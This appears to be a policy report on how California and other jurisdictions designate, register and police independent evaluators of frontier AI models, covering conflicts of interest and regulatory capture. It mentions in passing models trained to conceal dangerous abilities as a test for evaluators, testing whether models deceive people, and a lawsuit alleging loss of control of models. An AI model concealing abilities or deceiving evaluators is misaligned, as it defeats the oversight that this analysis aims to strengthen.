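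**Applying.** Companies, partnerships, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. They must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and enough documentation for GovOps to check the application. The law is somewhat unclear about whether applicants must do compliance audits. It defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, but a later clause lets an IVO register without doing compliance audits. GovOps should settle this early, because METR mostly tests models and reviews developers' risk assessments, and might not qualify if compliance audits are required.

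GovOps writes the criteria for qualifying as an IVO. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A developer can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. GovOps must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

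**Assessing a model.** The law does not list the risks an IVO must examine or the tests it must run. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a June 2026 version would have had a seven-member commission, including the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, write two standards, one for compliance with state law and another that set a higher bar for safety. Legislators removed the commission and both standards. GovOps therefore has to judge evaluators without an official definition of a safe model, and two IVOs could properly apply different thresholds to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

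**Reporting.** Each year, an IVO must send GovOps and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to its application, its funding or its governance policies. It does not have to report its findings about any model. If an IVO concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, SB 813 would not require anyone to tell the state.

**Losing the designation.** GovOps must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider poor adherence to standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing documentation, security lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Most of these failures would show up in the IVO's assessments and working files, which GovOps does not automatically receive. GovOps could probably solve this by requiring applicants to agree to inspections. The law sets no expiry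 date for a designation, although an early version of the bill used renewable three-year terms.

**Legal effect.** Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and an IVO's work is not a state endorsement of a model. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it does not decide the case. The 2025 version offered developers much stronger legal protection. According to the bill history in CalMatters, private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Careless certification could have helped a negligent developer avoid liability. The enacted version reduces that risk, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

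California's Executive Order N-9-26 moved up GovOps's deadline for publishing its requirements, procedures and criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. If GovOps designated an IVO in July 2027, the first annual report would be due no earlier than July 2028.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public registry before they offer, sell or carry out such an audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters. They must give GovOps specified information, pay an annual fee and display their registration number in their advertising. After an audit, the auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. The digest does not mention a duty to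 send the report to the state.

Members of the public can report misconduct. GovOps can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors cannot seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. If GovOps finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The board knows a great deal about independence and record-keeping but has no obvious expertise in AI.

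The executive order requires GovOps to set up the registry by December 1, 2027, thirteen months early. An executive order cannot change when registration becomes mandatory, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

Registration does not establish that an auditor is any good. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The criticism is fair, but a registry would at least let California count auditors and exclude dishonest ones.

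The registry may also be expensive. GovOps expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the July 2025 version, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That is 43% to 85% of the cost of the twenty-person testing unit priced earlier. The enacted version may cost less, and fees should cover some of it.

### Voluntary and compulsory audits

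A developer that expects a bad result has the least reason to hire an IVO. Legislators have tried several times to make hiring one mandatory.

| Measure | Must developers hire an outsider? | The outsider's task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes, every year from 2026 | Audit compliance, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as introduced in 2025 | Yes, every year | Audit compliance | No audit duty in the final act |
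| SB 53, California, earlier version | Yes, from 2030 | Audit compliance | Duty removed before passage |
| Illinois's frontier law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Audit compliance | Enacted |
| SB 813, California | No | Assess risks by its own methods | Enacted |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes, from training to deployment | Test models and verify safety | Needs legislation |
| Assure Act, California | Yes, inside the company | Oversee development | Introduced in December 2026 |

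What a compliance audit examines depends on what the law requires of developers. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, so auditors would have had to judge whether the developer had obeyed that rule. That is hard to do without some view of how dangerous the model is. Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a developer has kept the promises in its own framework. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted audit report, whereas Illinois officials can request only a redacted one.

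New York dropped its audit duty during the negotiations over RAISE, although the proposed second act would bring independent audits back. California changed direction faster. Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom issued an order asking GovOps whether the state should require large developers to embed IVOs on site. He also asked whether IVOs should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and continually check that a model's "kill switch" works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

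GovOps's November report goes further than SB 813 in two ways. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Including training matters because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an evaluator who arrives the week before release would miss that period.

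California legislators introduced a package of AI bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session. One of them, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The wider package covers safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

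*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) describes a McNerney bill without naming it, probably the Assure Act. The bill would require continuous oversight by evaluators established under an earlier law, presumably the IVOs of SB 813. If so, an organisation that GovOps designated for a voluntary scheme could later be involved when the state decides whether to stop a training run. GovOps should therefore set its criteria with the compulsory role in mind from the start.

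Critics of compulsory audits say the profession is not ready. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing was costly and still developing, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of an early version of AB 1405. Anthropic once held a similar view. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require some third-party testing, but thought it was not obvious what kind would be effective.

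By June 2026 Anthropic had changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, as well as reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including criticism of how the developer had treated it.

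These terms are more useful to a state than anything in SB 813, because they would give officials a published second opinion on every risk report. However, a developer's support for regulation does not prove that it is good, and a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have already given outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

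In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people, while Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

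| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent |
| Developer's control over the text | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

The best evidence for giving evaluators this kind of access is that Anthropic discovered its fourth intrusion into an outside system only while assembling files for METR. An evaluator with access only to a public interface would not have asked for those files.

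However, the comparison with bank examiners overstates private evaluators' authority. Bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see a bank's records and report to an agency that can discipline the bank. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, which the company could presumably withdraw. METR found with its October assessment that even narrow redactions can remove a lot. At OpenAI, a delay of a few weeks could leave an assessor's report out of date before anyone read it.

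GovOps will have to decide whether an embedded evaluator is independent enough to be an IVO. The criteria in SB 813 include whether the evaluator has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Six people who use Anthropic's offices, accounts and computers arguably depend on it operationally, but without that access they would know much less. A sensible rule would allow this dependence but require the contract to protect the evaluator's conclusions. For example, the contract could give the evaluator the right to tell GovOps confidentially when a developer has refused a request or redacted something important.

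### Are there enough evaluators?

The two companies share four embedded organisations, and METR works at both. More developers will soon seek help meeting the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors.

Under the earlier assumptions, testing six developers' combined 24 releases a year in each of Amodei's four areas would take 96 full evaluations and about 400 people, including support staff. If each developer instead had six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic does, those 36 evaluators could complete about 14 of the 96 evaluations a year, working on nothing else.

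That comparison is somewhat unfair to embedded evaluators, who can use a developer's test environments instead of building their own. They can also check the developer's tests, which is much quicker than repeating them. But relying on the developer's environments and tests means that mandatory verification at every stage would at first consist mostly of experts reviewing the developer's work.

New duties could quickly use up the available experts. Another bill in the December package, from Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta, would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Verifiers would have to check 60 reports a year, finishing each laboratory's report before its next one arrived.

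The same few people also keep changing employers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues report that one author of their SB 53 report has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a third works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. California has gained at least one employee who has worked closely on these questions, but hiring five experienced testers from private evaluators might reduce the supply of evaluations that the state hopes to supervise.

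A shortage of evaluators also weakens the threat of losing a designation. If GovOps suspended METR as an IVO under a compulsory scheme, both Anthropic and OpenAI might have to find a replacement immediately, or stop work until they did. GovOps would therefore be under great pressure to overlook any problem that warranted suspension.

Far more people can audit a company's conduct than can test a model. A good accounting firm could check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, kept the logs and told its board about the results. California could give that work to registered auditors and save specialist evaluators for the models. It could also phase in compulsory testing, starting with the most capable model from each developer and one or two threats. Testing six developers' models for two threats would mean 12 full evaluations a year, which would require about 50 people on the earlier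 assumptions. Evaluators could realistically recruit and train that many over a couple of years, and guaranteed demand would give them a reason to do so.

### Can the state judge the judges?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's November recommendations, has long argued for licensed private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. They propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw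 the licence of any that failed.

In 2025, Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, proposed that companies could volunteer for private oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits, much as in the first version of SB 813.

The enacted SB 813 adopts the licences in Hadfield and Clark's design, but it does not set outcomes or require companies to buy licensed evaluators' services. Without those two parts, competition could favour the evaluators that developers find most convenient. The November recommendations would add both, so they are much closer to that design.

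The theory depends on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. It can do this where failures are common, as when California compares how often each garage's cars fail their next smog check. Catastrophes from AI are too rare for this. If an evaluator approved 24 models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that a better evaluator would have prevented, it would still have about a 79% chance of getting through its first year without a disaster and about a 49% chance of getting through three. The government could not tell from the evaluator's record that it was bad until after a catastrophe.

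The state therefore needs evidence that arrives sooner. It could get some without repeating a full evaluation:

- **Planted faults.** A university could train an open-weight model to conceal a dangerous ability, and GovOps could ask every IVO to examine it. An evaluator that finds such faults only half the time has a 3% chance of finding five out of five.
- **Duplicate assessments.** Two IVOs could test the same model for the same threat without seeing each other's work. If they disagreed, GovOps would know where to look.
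- **Predictions.** An IVO could state before a release how long a skilled attacker would need to bypass the safeguards. Thousands of users will soon try. If hobbyists manage it in a day and the IVO predicted several weeks, officials do not need a laboratory to see that something went wrong.
- **Working files.** State staff could read the logs of a few assessments, recalculate the results and check the number of attempts and the budget.

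Each of these checks can mislead. Evaluators may try harder when they know the state has planted a fault, and an open-weight model may be easier to examine than the newest closed one. Two IVOs that use the same benchmarks can make the same mistake. Predictions work well for safeguards but poorly for abilities that few users will try to draw out. Files can show how much an evaluator spent on a test, but the reader needs experience to judge whether it was enough.

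Hadfield's premise is therefore only partly true. A competent state office could probably identify a careless or unskilled evaluator within a year or two, but it could not confirm a skilled evaluator's conclusion that a model is safe, because the model may have abilities that nobody has yet elicited. This is a good reason to keep SB 813's approach, which treats an audit as evidence in court but not as conclusive. A law that automatically allowed any release an IVO approved would rely on private evaluations more than the state could justify.

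### The minimum staff

To judge evaluators, a state needs fewer people than it would need to replace them, but some of them must be just as skilled. Five permanent posts would probably be the minimum:

- **An evaluation lead** who has personally run tests on frontier models, and can tell when a tester gave up too early.
- **A statistician who can program,** to recalculate results from logs and mark the tests with planted faults.
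- **A security engineer,** to inspect the evaluators' test environments and their protection of confidential material.
- **An investigator with audit experience,** to examine contracts, funding and complaints.
- **An administrative lawyer,** to write the criteria and defend a suspension when an evaluator appeals.

The office would also need biologists and other specialists on call, whom it could borrow from universities.

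By a rough estimate, five people could just about handle the work for eight IVOs. Reviewing each application might take six person-weeks, or 48 in total. Reading the files of three assessments by each IVO, at two weeks per assessment, would take another 48. Preparing two models with planted faults and marking the results might take 38, and handling complaints and suspensions might take 20. That makes 154 person-weeks, and a team of five could supply 160 on the earlier assumptions. These figures are guesses, and they leave no time for reading developers' filings. At $250,000 to $300,000 a post, the staff would cost $1.25 million to $1.5 million a year, before any payments to specialists.

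The evaluation lead is the one person the state should not hire on contract. Most outsiders qualified to judge METR's work are employed by METR, a competitor or a company that METR evaluates. The state may also need the lead in court. Focal News reports that Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of models under development and failing to disclose this promptly. In such a case, the developer can call its own engineers and the evaluators it pays as witnesses, and the attorney general will need someone who can explain to a judge what their tests missed.

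GovOps has less than five months to publish its IVO criteria, so it will probably have to write them before it has hired the people who will apply them. The expert in Cal OES and the group that advised on the November report could help. SB 813 requires GovOps to review the criteria regularly, so the first version does not have to be final. But that version needs to include the right to inspect an IVO's files, because evaluators will be much easier to persuade before they are designated than afterwards.

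## Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A skilled evaluator can still have reasons to go easy on a developer, such as needing its permission to see a model, depending on its fees, or hoping to work there. These are conflicts of interest, circumstances that give someone a reason to neglect their duty. Regulatory capture is an outcome, and a much more serious charge. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the term for regulation that an industry's deliberate efforts repeatedly shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Making a mistake, or accepting a company's argument because it is right, does not mean a regulator has been captured.

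Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The charge has little support in the state frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. It would be more plausible if a state made small developers buy evaluations that only large ones could easily afford.

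An industry can capture a regulator by four main routes:

- paying the auditors whose reports the regulator uses
- controlling the information the regulator needs
- exchanging staff with the regulator
- using its importance to the local economy to put pressure on politicians

All of these things also happen innocently, so a state needs to know what evidence would distinguish capture from ordinary contact.

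### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under SB 813 and the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as is normal in accounting and many other fields. A company can pay for an audit and get a harsh one, so this arrangement alone is not evidence of capture. Better evidence would be audit reports that err in the client's favour when checked against independent measurements of the same thing. Few regulators pay for such measurements, but the Indian state of Gujarat took part in an experiment that included them.

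In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The system's safeguards required audit teams to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

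*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system of third-party pollution audits it studied was largely corrupt. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. A longer report on the same experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

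The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for new ones, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
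- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% were actually in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

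The new rules made such false readings 80% less likely. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more accurate under the new ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

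Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The proper audits and repeat checks cost about $580 more per plant per year.

Accurate reports probably mattered because the board acted on reports of high pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. Duflo and colleagues also ran a parallel trial that more than doubled government inspections. In their preliminary analysis, the extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution, which they attribute to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. An AI office could have the same problem if it had the right to visit developers but could do little about what it found.

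Because the researchers tested the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and auditors would still win clients by being lenient if they were not assigned at random.

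Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, three years after its leaders approved the reforms, because the court also had to agree. By 2019 it had not introduced independent repeat checks in the field. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. If the auditors did block the checks, the board had escaped some of the polluters' influence but come under that of the auditors it licensed, a risk California could also face with its IVOs.

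### What carries over to AI audits

A state could copy random assignment and pooled payment almost directly, because neither requires knowing the correct test result. Repeat checks are harder to copy, because competent teams' results for the same AI model vary much more than their readings from the same chimney.

A second AI evaluation is informative mainly when it finds an ability the first one missed. A state can still compare a report with the evaluator's logs. That would expose the kind of cheating that seems to have been common in Gujarat, where auditors reported measurements they had not made.

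States should not copy the accuracy bonus. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team would encourage both teams to run the same standard tests, and an evaluator who discovered something unusual might lose money. A bonus for demonstrating a dangerous ability would be easier to verify, but it would reward evaluators for alarming results.

In Gujarat, the government set the limit. When most reports fell just below it, the researchers considered whether officials had chosen a limit that plants could already meet, but the colleges' measurements ruled that out. Under the state frontier laws, however, developers write their own danger thresholds, so a developer could choose a convenient threshold and then pass an honest audit. Changing how auditors are paid would not prevent this. The state would have to set minimum thresholds itself, as the November recommendations to Governor Newsom propose.

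### When the company knows more than the regulator

Officials often need a company's engineers to explain how its product works, and there is nothing wrong with asking them. But it is a sign of capture if officials keep accepting the company's account without checking it, or set aside contrary evidence from their own experts. Both happened during the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused a software system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the agency's interests while working for the company.

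The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report of its 18-month investigation in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

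This part of the failure came mainly from the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions. That is closer to capture, because the agency had the expertise and chose not to use it. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises company managers who interfere with those employees' work.

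METR's six evaluators inside Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives, because Anthropic cannot promote or dismiss them. But the FAA had many engineers of its own who could have asked for the simulator result. A state with one or two technical employees would be much more likely to miss such a result.

Companies can also mislead the public when good evidence exists. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Bommasani and colleagues, who give the tobacco industry as an example and conclude that transparency needs independent verification. But evaluators usually need a developer's help to verify its claims, so keeping them at a distance would make them look more independent but leave them less informed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries,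 such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and relied on a model from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack. An evaluator that needs a gift of that size to investigate a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This does not establish that METR softened its findings, and without the credits it might have examined far fewer records. But the state could reasonably have paid for them, since $400,000 is about 3% of the $11.7 million annual budget estimated earlier for a twenty-person state testing unit.

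The need for access can influence evaluators even when developers don't pay them. In a CalMatters article that Lost Coast Outpost republished as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving out to protect their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and does not identify an altered report, but it describes a pressure that publication rights alone cannot remove, since an evaluator who is free to publish criticism may still withhold it to keep access.

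### Movement between government, evaluators and developers

A former employee of an AI developer can tell a state which test records to ask for, and a former official can help a company understand the law. To show that the prospect of a job influenced a regulator, a researcher would need to find that the regulator treated the future employer better than similar companies before joining it.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found this pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The prospect of private work seemed to make most of these lawyers more aggressive, perhaps because winning difficult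 cases showed off their skills, but there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

AI evaluators could respond either way. Finding a dangerous ability that a developer had missed would be an excellent advertisement for an evaluator's skill. But outsiders would be unlikely to notice if an evaluator decided not to pursue an ambiguous result, so leniency is more likely in those cases.

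The November 2026 report on SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues shows how closely connected the field is. According to its notes, six of its 18 authors and advisers had changed employers by publication. Three moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the contributor now at Anthropic, also co-led the 2025 expert report that Newsom had requested. According to the notes, he completed his work on the new report while still at Carnegie, the think tank that published it. Nothing in these disclosures suggests that anyone changed a recommendation to get a job, and the new report calls for stronger evaluation of developers, which does not obviously favour them. Still, an official at Cal OES could soon review a filing from a former co-author's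 employer. A public record of such connections would let the official hand that filing to a colleague, if one is available.

### Pressure from a large local employer

AI companies are major employers and taxpayers in California, so politicians have legitimate reasons to care whether these companies stay. Lobbying can also improve a law. Anthropic's 2024 objections to SB 1047, for example, drew on its experience of trying to apply its own safety policy. Evidence of capture would include officials repeatedly making changes that companies had requested in private, without giving a public reason, or enforcing the law more gently against local developers than against others.

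The state bills offer mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Legislators removed mandatory audits from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which helped developers, but the shortage of qualified auditors was a legitimate reason to hesitate. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 and AI safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill passed in a weaker form. The California attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI is evidence that the state will still confront a prominent local company.

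Companies can also pressure individual politicians. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Such spending is legal, but it may deter other legislators from pursuing AI bills.

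By contrast, roughly three-quarters of Californians said in a 2026 Carnegie survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Lost Coast Outpost. But while the developer will know when a state closes an investigation or leaves an evaluator's post empty, most voters will never hear about it.

Gujarat's government also emphasised economic growth, and industrial pollution grew beyond what the state's regulator could control. The audits began only because farmers sued over waste in an irrigation canal. In the United States, an independently elected attorney general, or another state with no large developer to protect, could apply similar outside pressure.

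### Safeguards and their costs

The best place to start is with who chooses and pays the evaluator. A state could group IVOs by specialty and randomly assign one from the relevant group, while letting the developer object in writing to a conflict of interest or a security risk. Developers would lose the option of choosing a team that already knows their systems. Some groups might also contain only one or two evaluators, and random assignment would make no difference if, for example, METR were the only choice.

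Pooled payment would require the state to set a fair price. If outside evaluators charged $2.4 million per full evaluation, the cost estimated earlier for the state unit, evaluating each of 24 releases once would cost about $58 million a year. If the state set the price too low, honest work would lose money, as it did in Gujarat's old market. A state can also change the timing of payments without creating a pool. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required companies to pay credit rating agencies upfront. Upfront payment makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee until it sees a favourable rating.

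Repeating a fifth of those evaluations, as the experiment did with pollution readings, would mean repeating about five a year. That would cost $12 million, slightly more than the whole twenty-person unit. Repeating one existing test on five models would be more realistic because it would take about 100 person-weeks, a fifth of the time that unit has for evaluations.

Rotation costs less but is a weaker safeguard. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reporting was still common because auditors needed a reputation for leniency to attract their next client. Rotation also loses knowledge that an evaluator may have spent months acquiring. When Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, it did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported the idea. For embedded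 evaluators, replacing a few individuals each year while keeping the same organisation would probably work better.

A state would need to protect evaluators' access to make their publication rights effective. A contract could guarantee an evaluator two years of access inside a developer unless the evaluator breached security, so that the company could not end the arrangement after a critical report. Reports should also disclose free credits and any limits on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deception. Printing the level on a report's first page would help officials avoid mistaking a brief test for a thorough one. Developers would lose some control over when bad news appears, and a careless report could reveal a vulnerability.

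California already disqualifies officials from decisions that could materially affect a company in which they have invested $2,000 or more. Such a rule is harder to apply to people who leave an AI company, because they may own shares that they cannot sell until the company lists on a stock market or arranges a sale. If the state refused to hire them before then, the developer would partly control when its former employees could become regulators. It would be more sensible to let them work on other companies' models in the meantime. The rule should also exempt broad index funds, since otherwise almost anyone with a pension could have a conflict through Google, Microsoft or Nvidia.

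Cooling-off periods limit what people can do after leaving a job. California bars many former officials from paid lobbying of their old agency for one year, and New York has a similar two-year rule. Neither rule stops an evaluator from joining a developer immediately. A state could ban such moves for a year and pay the evaluator's salary during that time. If two of the unit's twelve evaluators left for developers each year, this would cost about $400,000 in pay, or 3% of the budget. The ban would also discourage applicants, because their skills could become outdated during a year away from frontier AI. California voids most agreements that stop people from working in their profession, so its Legislature would probably have to write the ban into law.

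### Would strict rules leave anyone to hire?

Critics of strict conflict rules could reasonably object that nearly everyone who can test a frontier model has worked for a developer, received money from one or depended on one for access. A rule that excluded all of them would leave the state with independent evaluators who could not do the job. Britain's AI Security Institute would probably do much worse work without the former developer employees on its staff.

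The solution is to restrict evaluators' tasks more often than their employment. Suppose two of the unit's twelve evaluators used to work at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. If none of them works on their former employer's models for two years, ten evaluators can still test each company's models, and all twelve can test other developers' models.

Small teams would find this rule harder to follow. If a five-person office's only evaluation lead used to work at Anthropic, nobody would be left to lead an evaluation of Claude. California and New York could exchange evaluation leads in such cases, or the office could let her explain Anthropic's systems to a colleague but not decide what to test or sign the finding. A written record of her advice would let someone else check it later.

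No one should evaluate a company while negotiating a job with it, own its shares while deciding a case about it, or receive a payment that depends on the result. These rules permanently exclude almost no one. Evaluators seem willing to accept some regulation, since more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independence.

The rules also need to cover managers and political appointees, who are much easier to replace than evaluators. At the FAA, managers overruled the technical experts. A state could discourage this by requiring any official who rejects an evaluator's finding to explain why in writing, and by letting the evaluator send the finding directly to the attorney general.

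## How Colorado and New York City set out to enforce AI laws

Colorado and New York City both imposed duties on companies that use AI before they had a working way to check compliance. Colorado repealed its law without enforcing it, and New York City enforced its law so weakly that state auditors called the effort ineffective. Both laws cover software that helps make decisions about individual people, such as whom to hire. Checking such software should be much easier than checking whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

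### What Colorado asked of companies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

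Suppose a large Denver hospital bought a program that ranks nurses' job applications. The developer would have had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give the hospital documents on the program's training data, its known limitations and how the developer had tested it for bias. The hospital, which the act calls a deployer, would also have owed reasonable care. It would have had to:

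- run a risk management programme
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial change to the program
- tell applicants about the program before it influenced a decision
- give rejected applicants the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible
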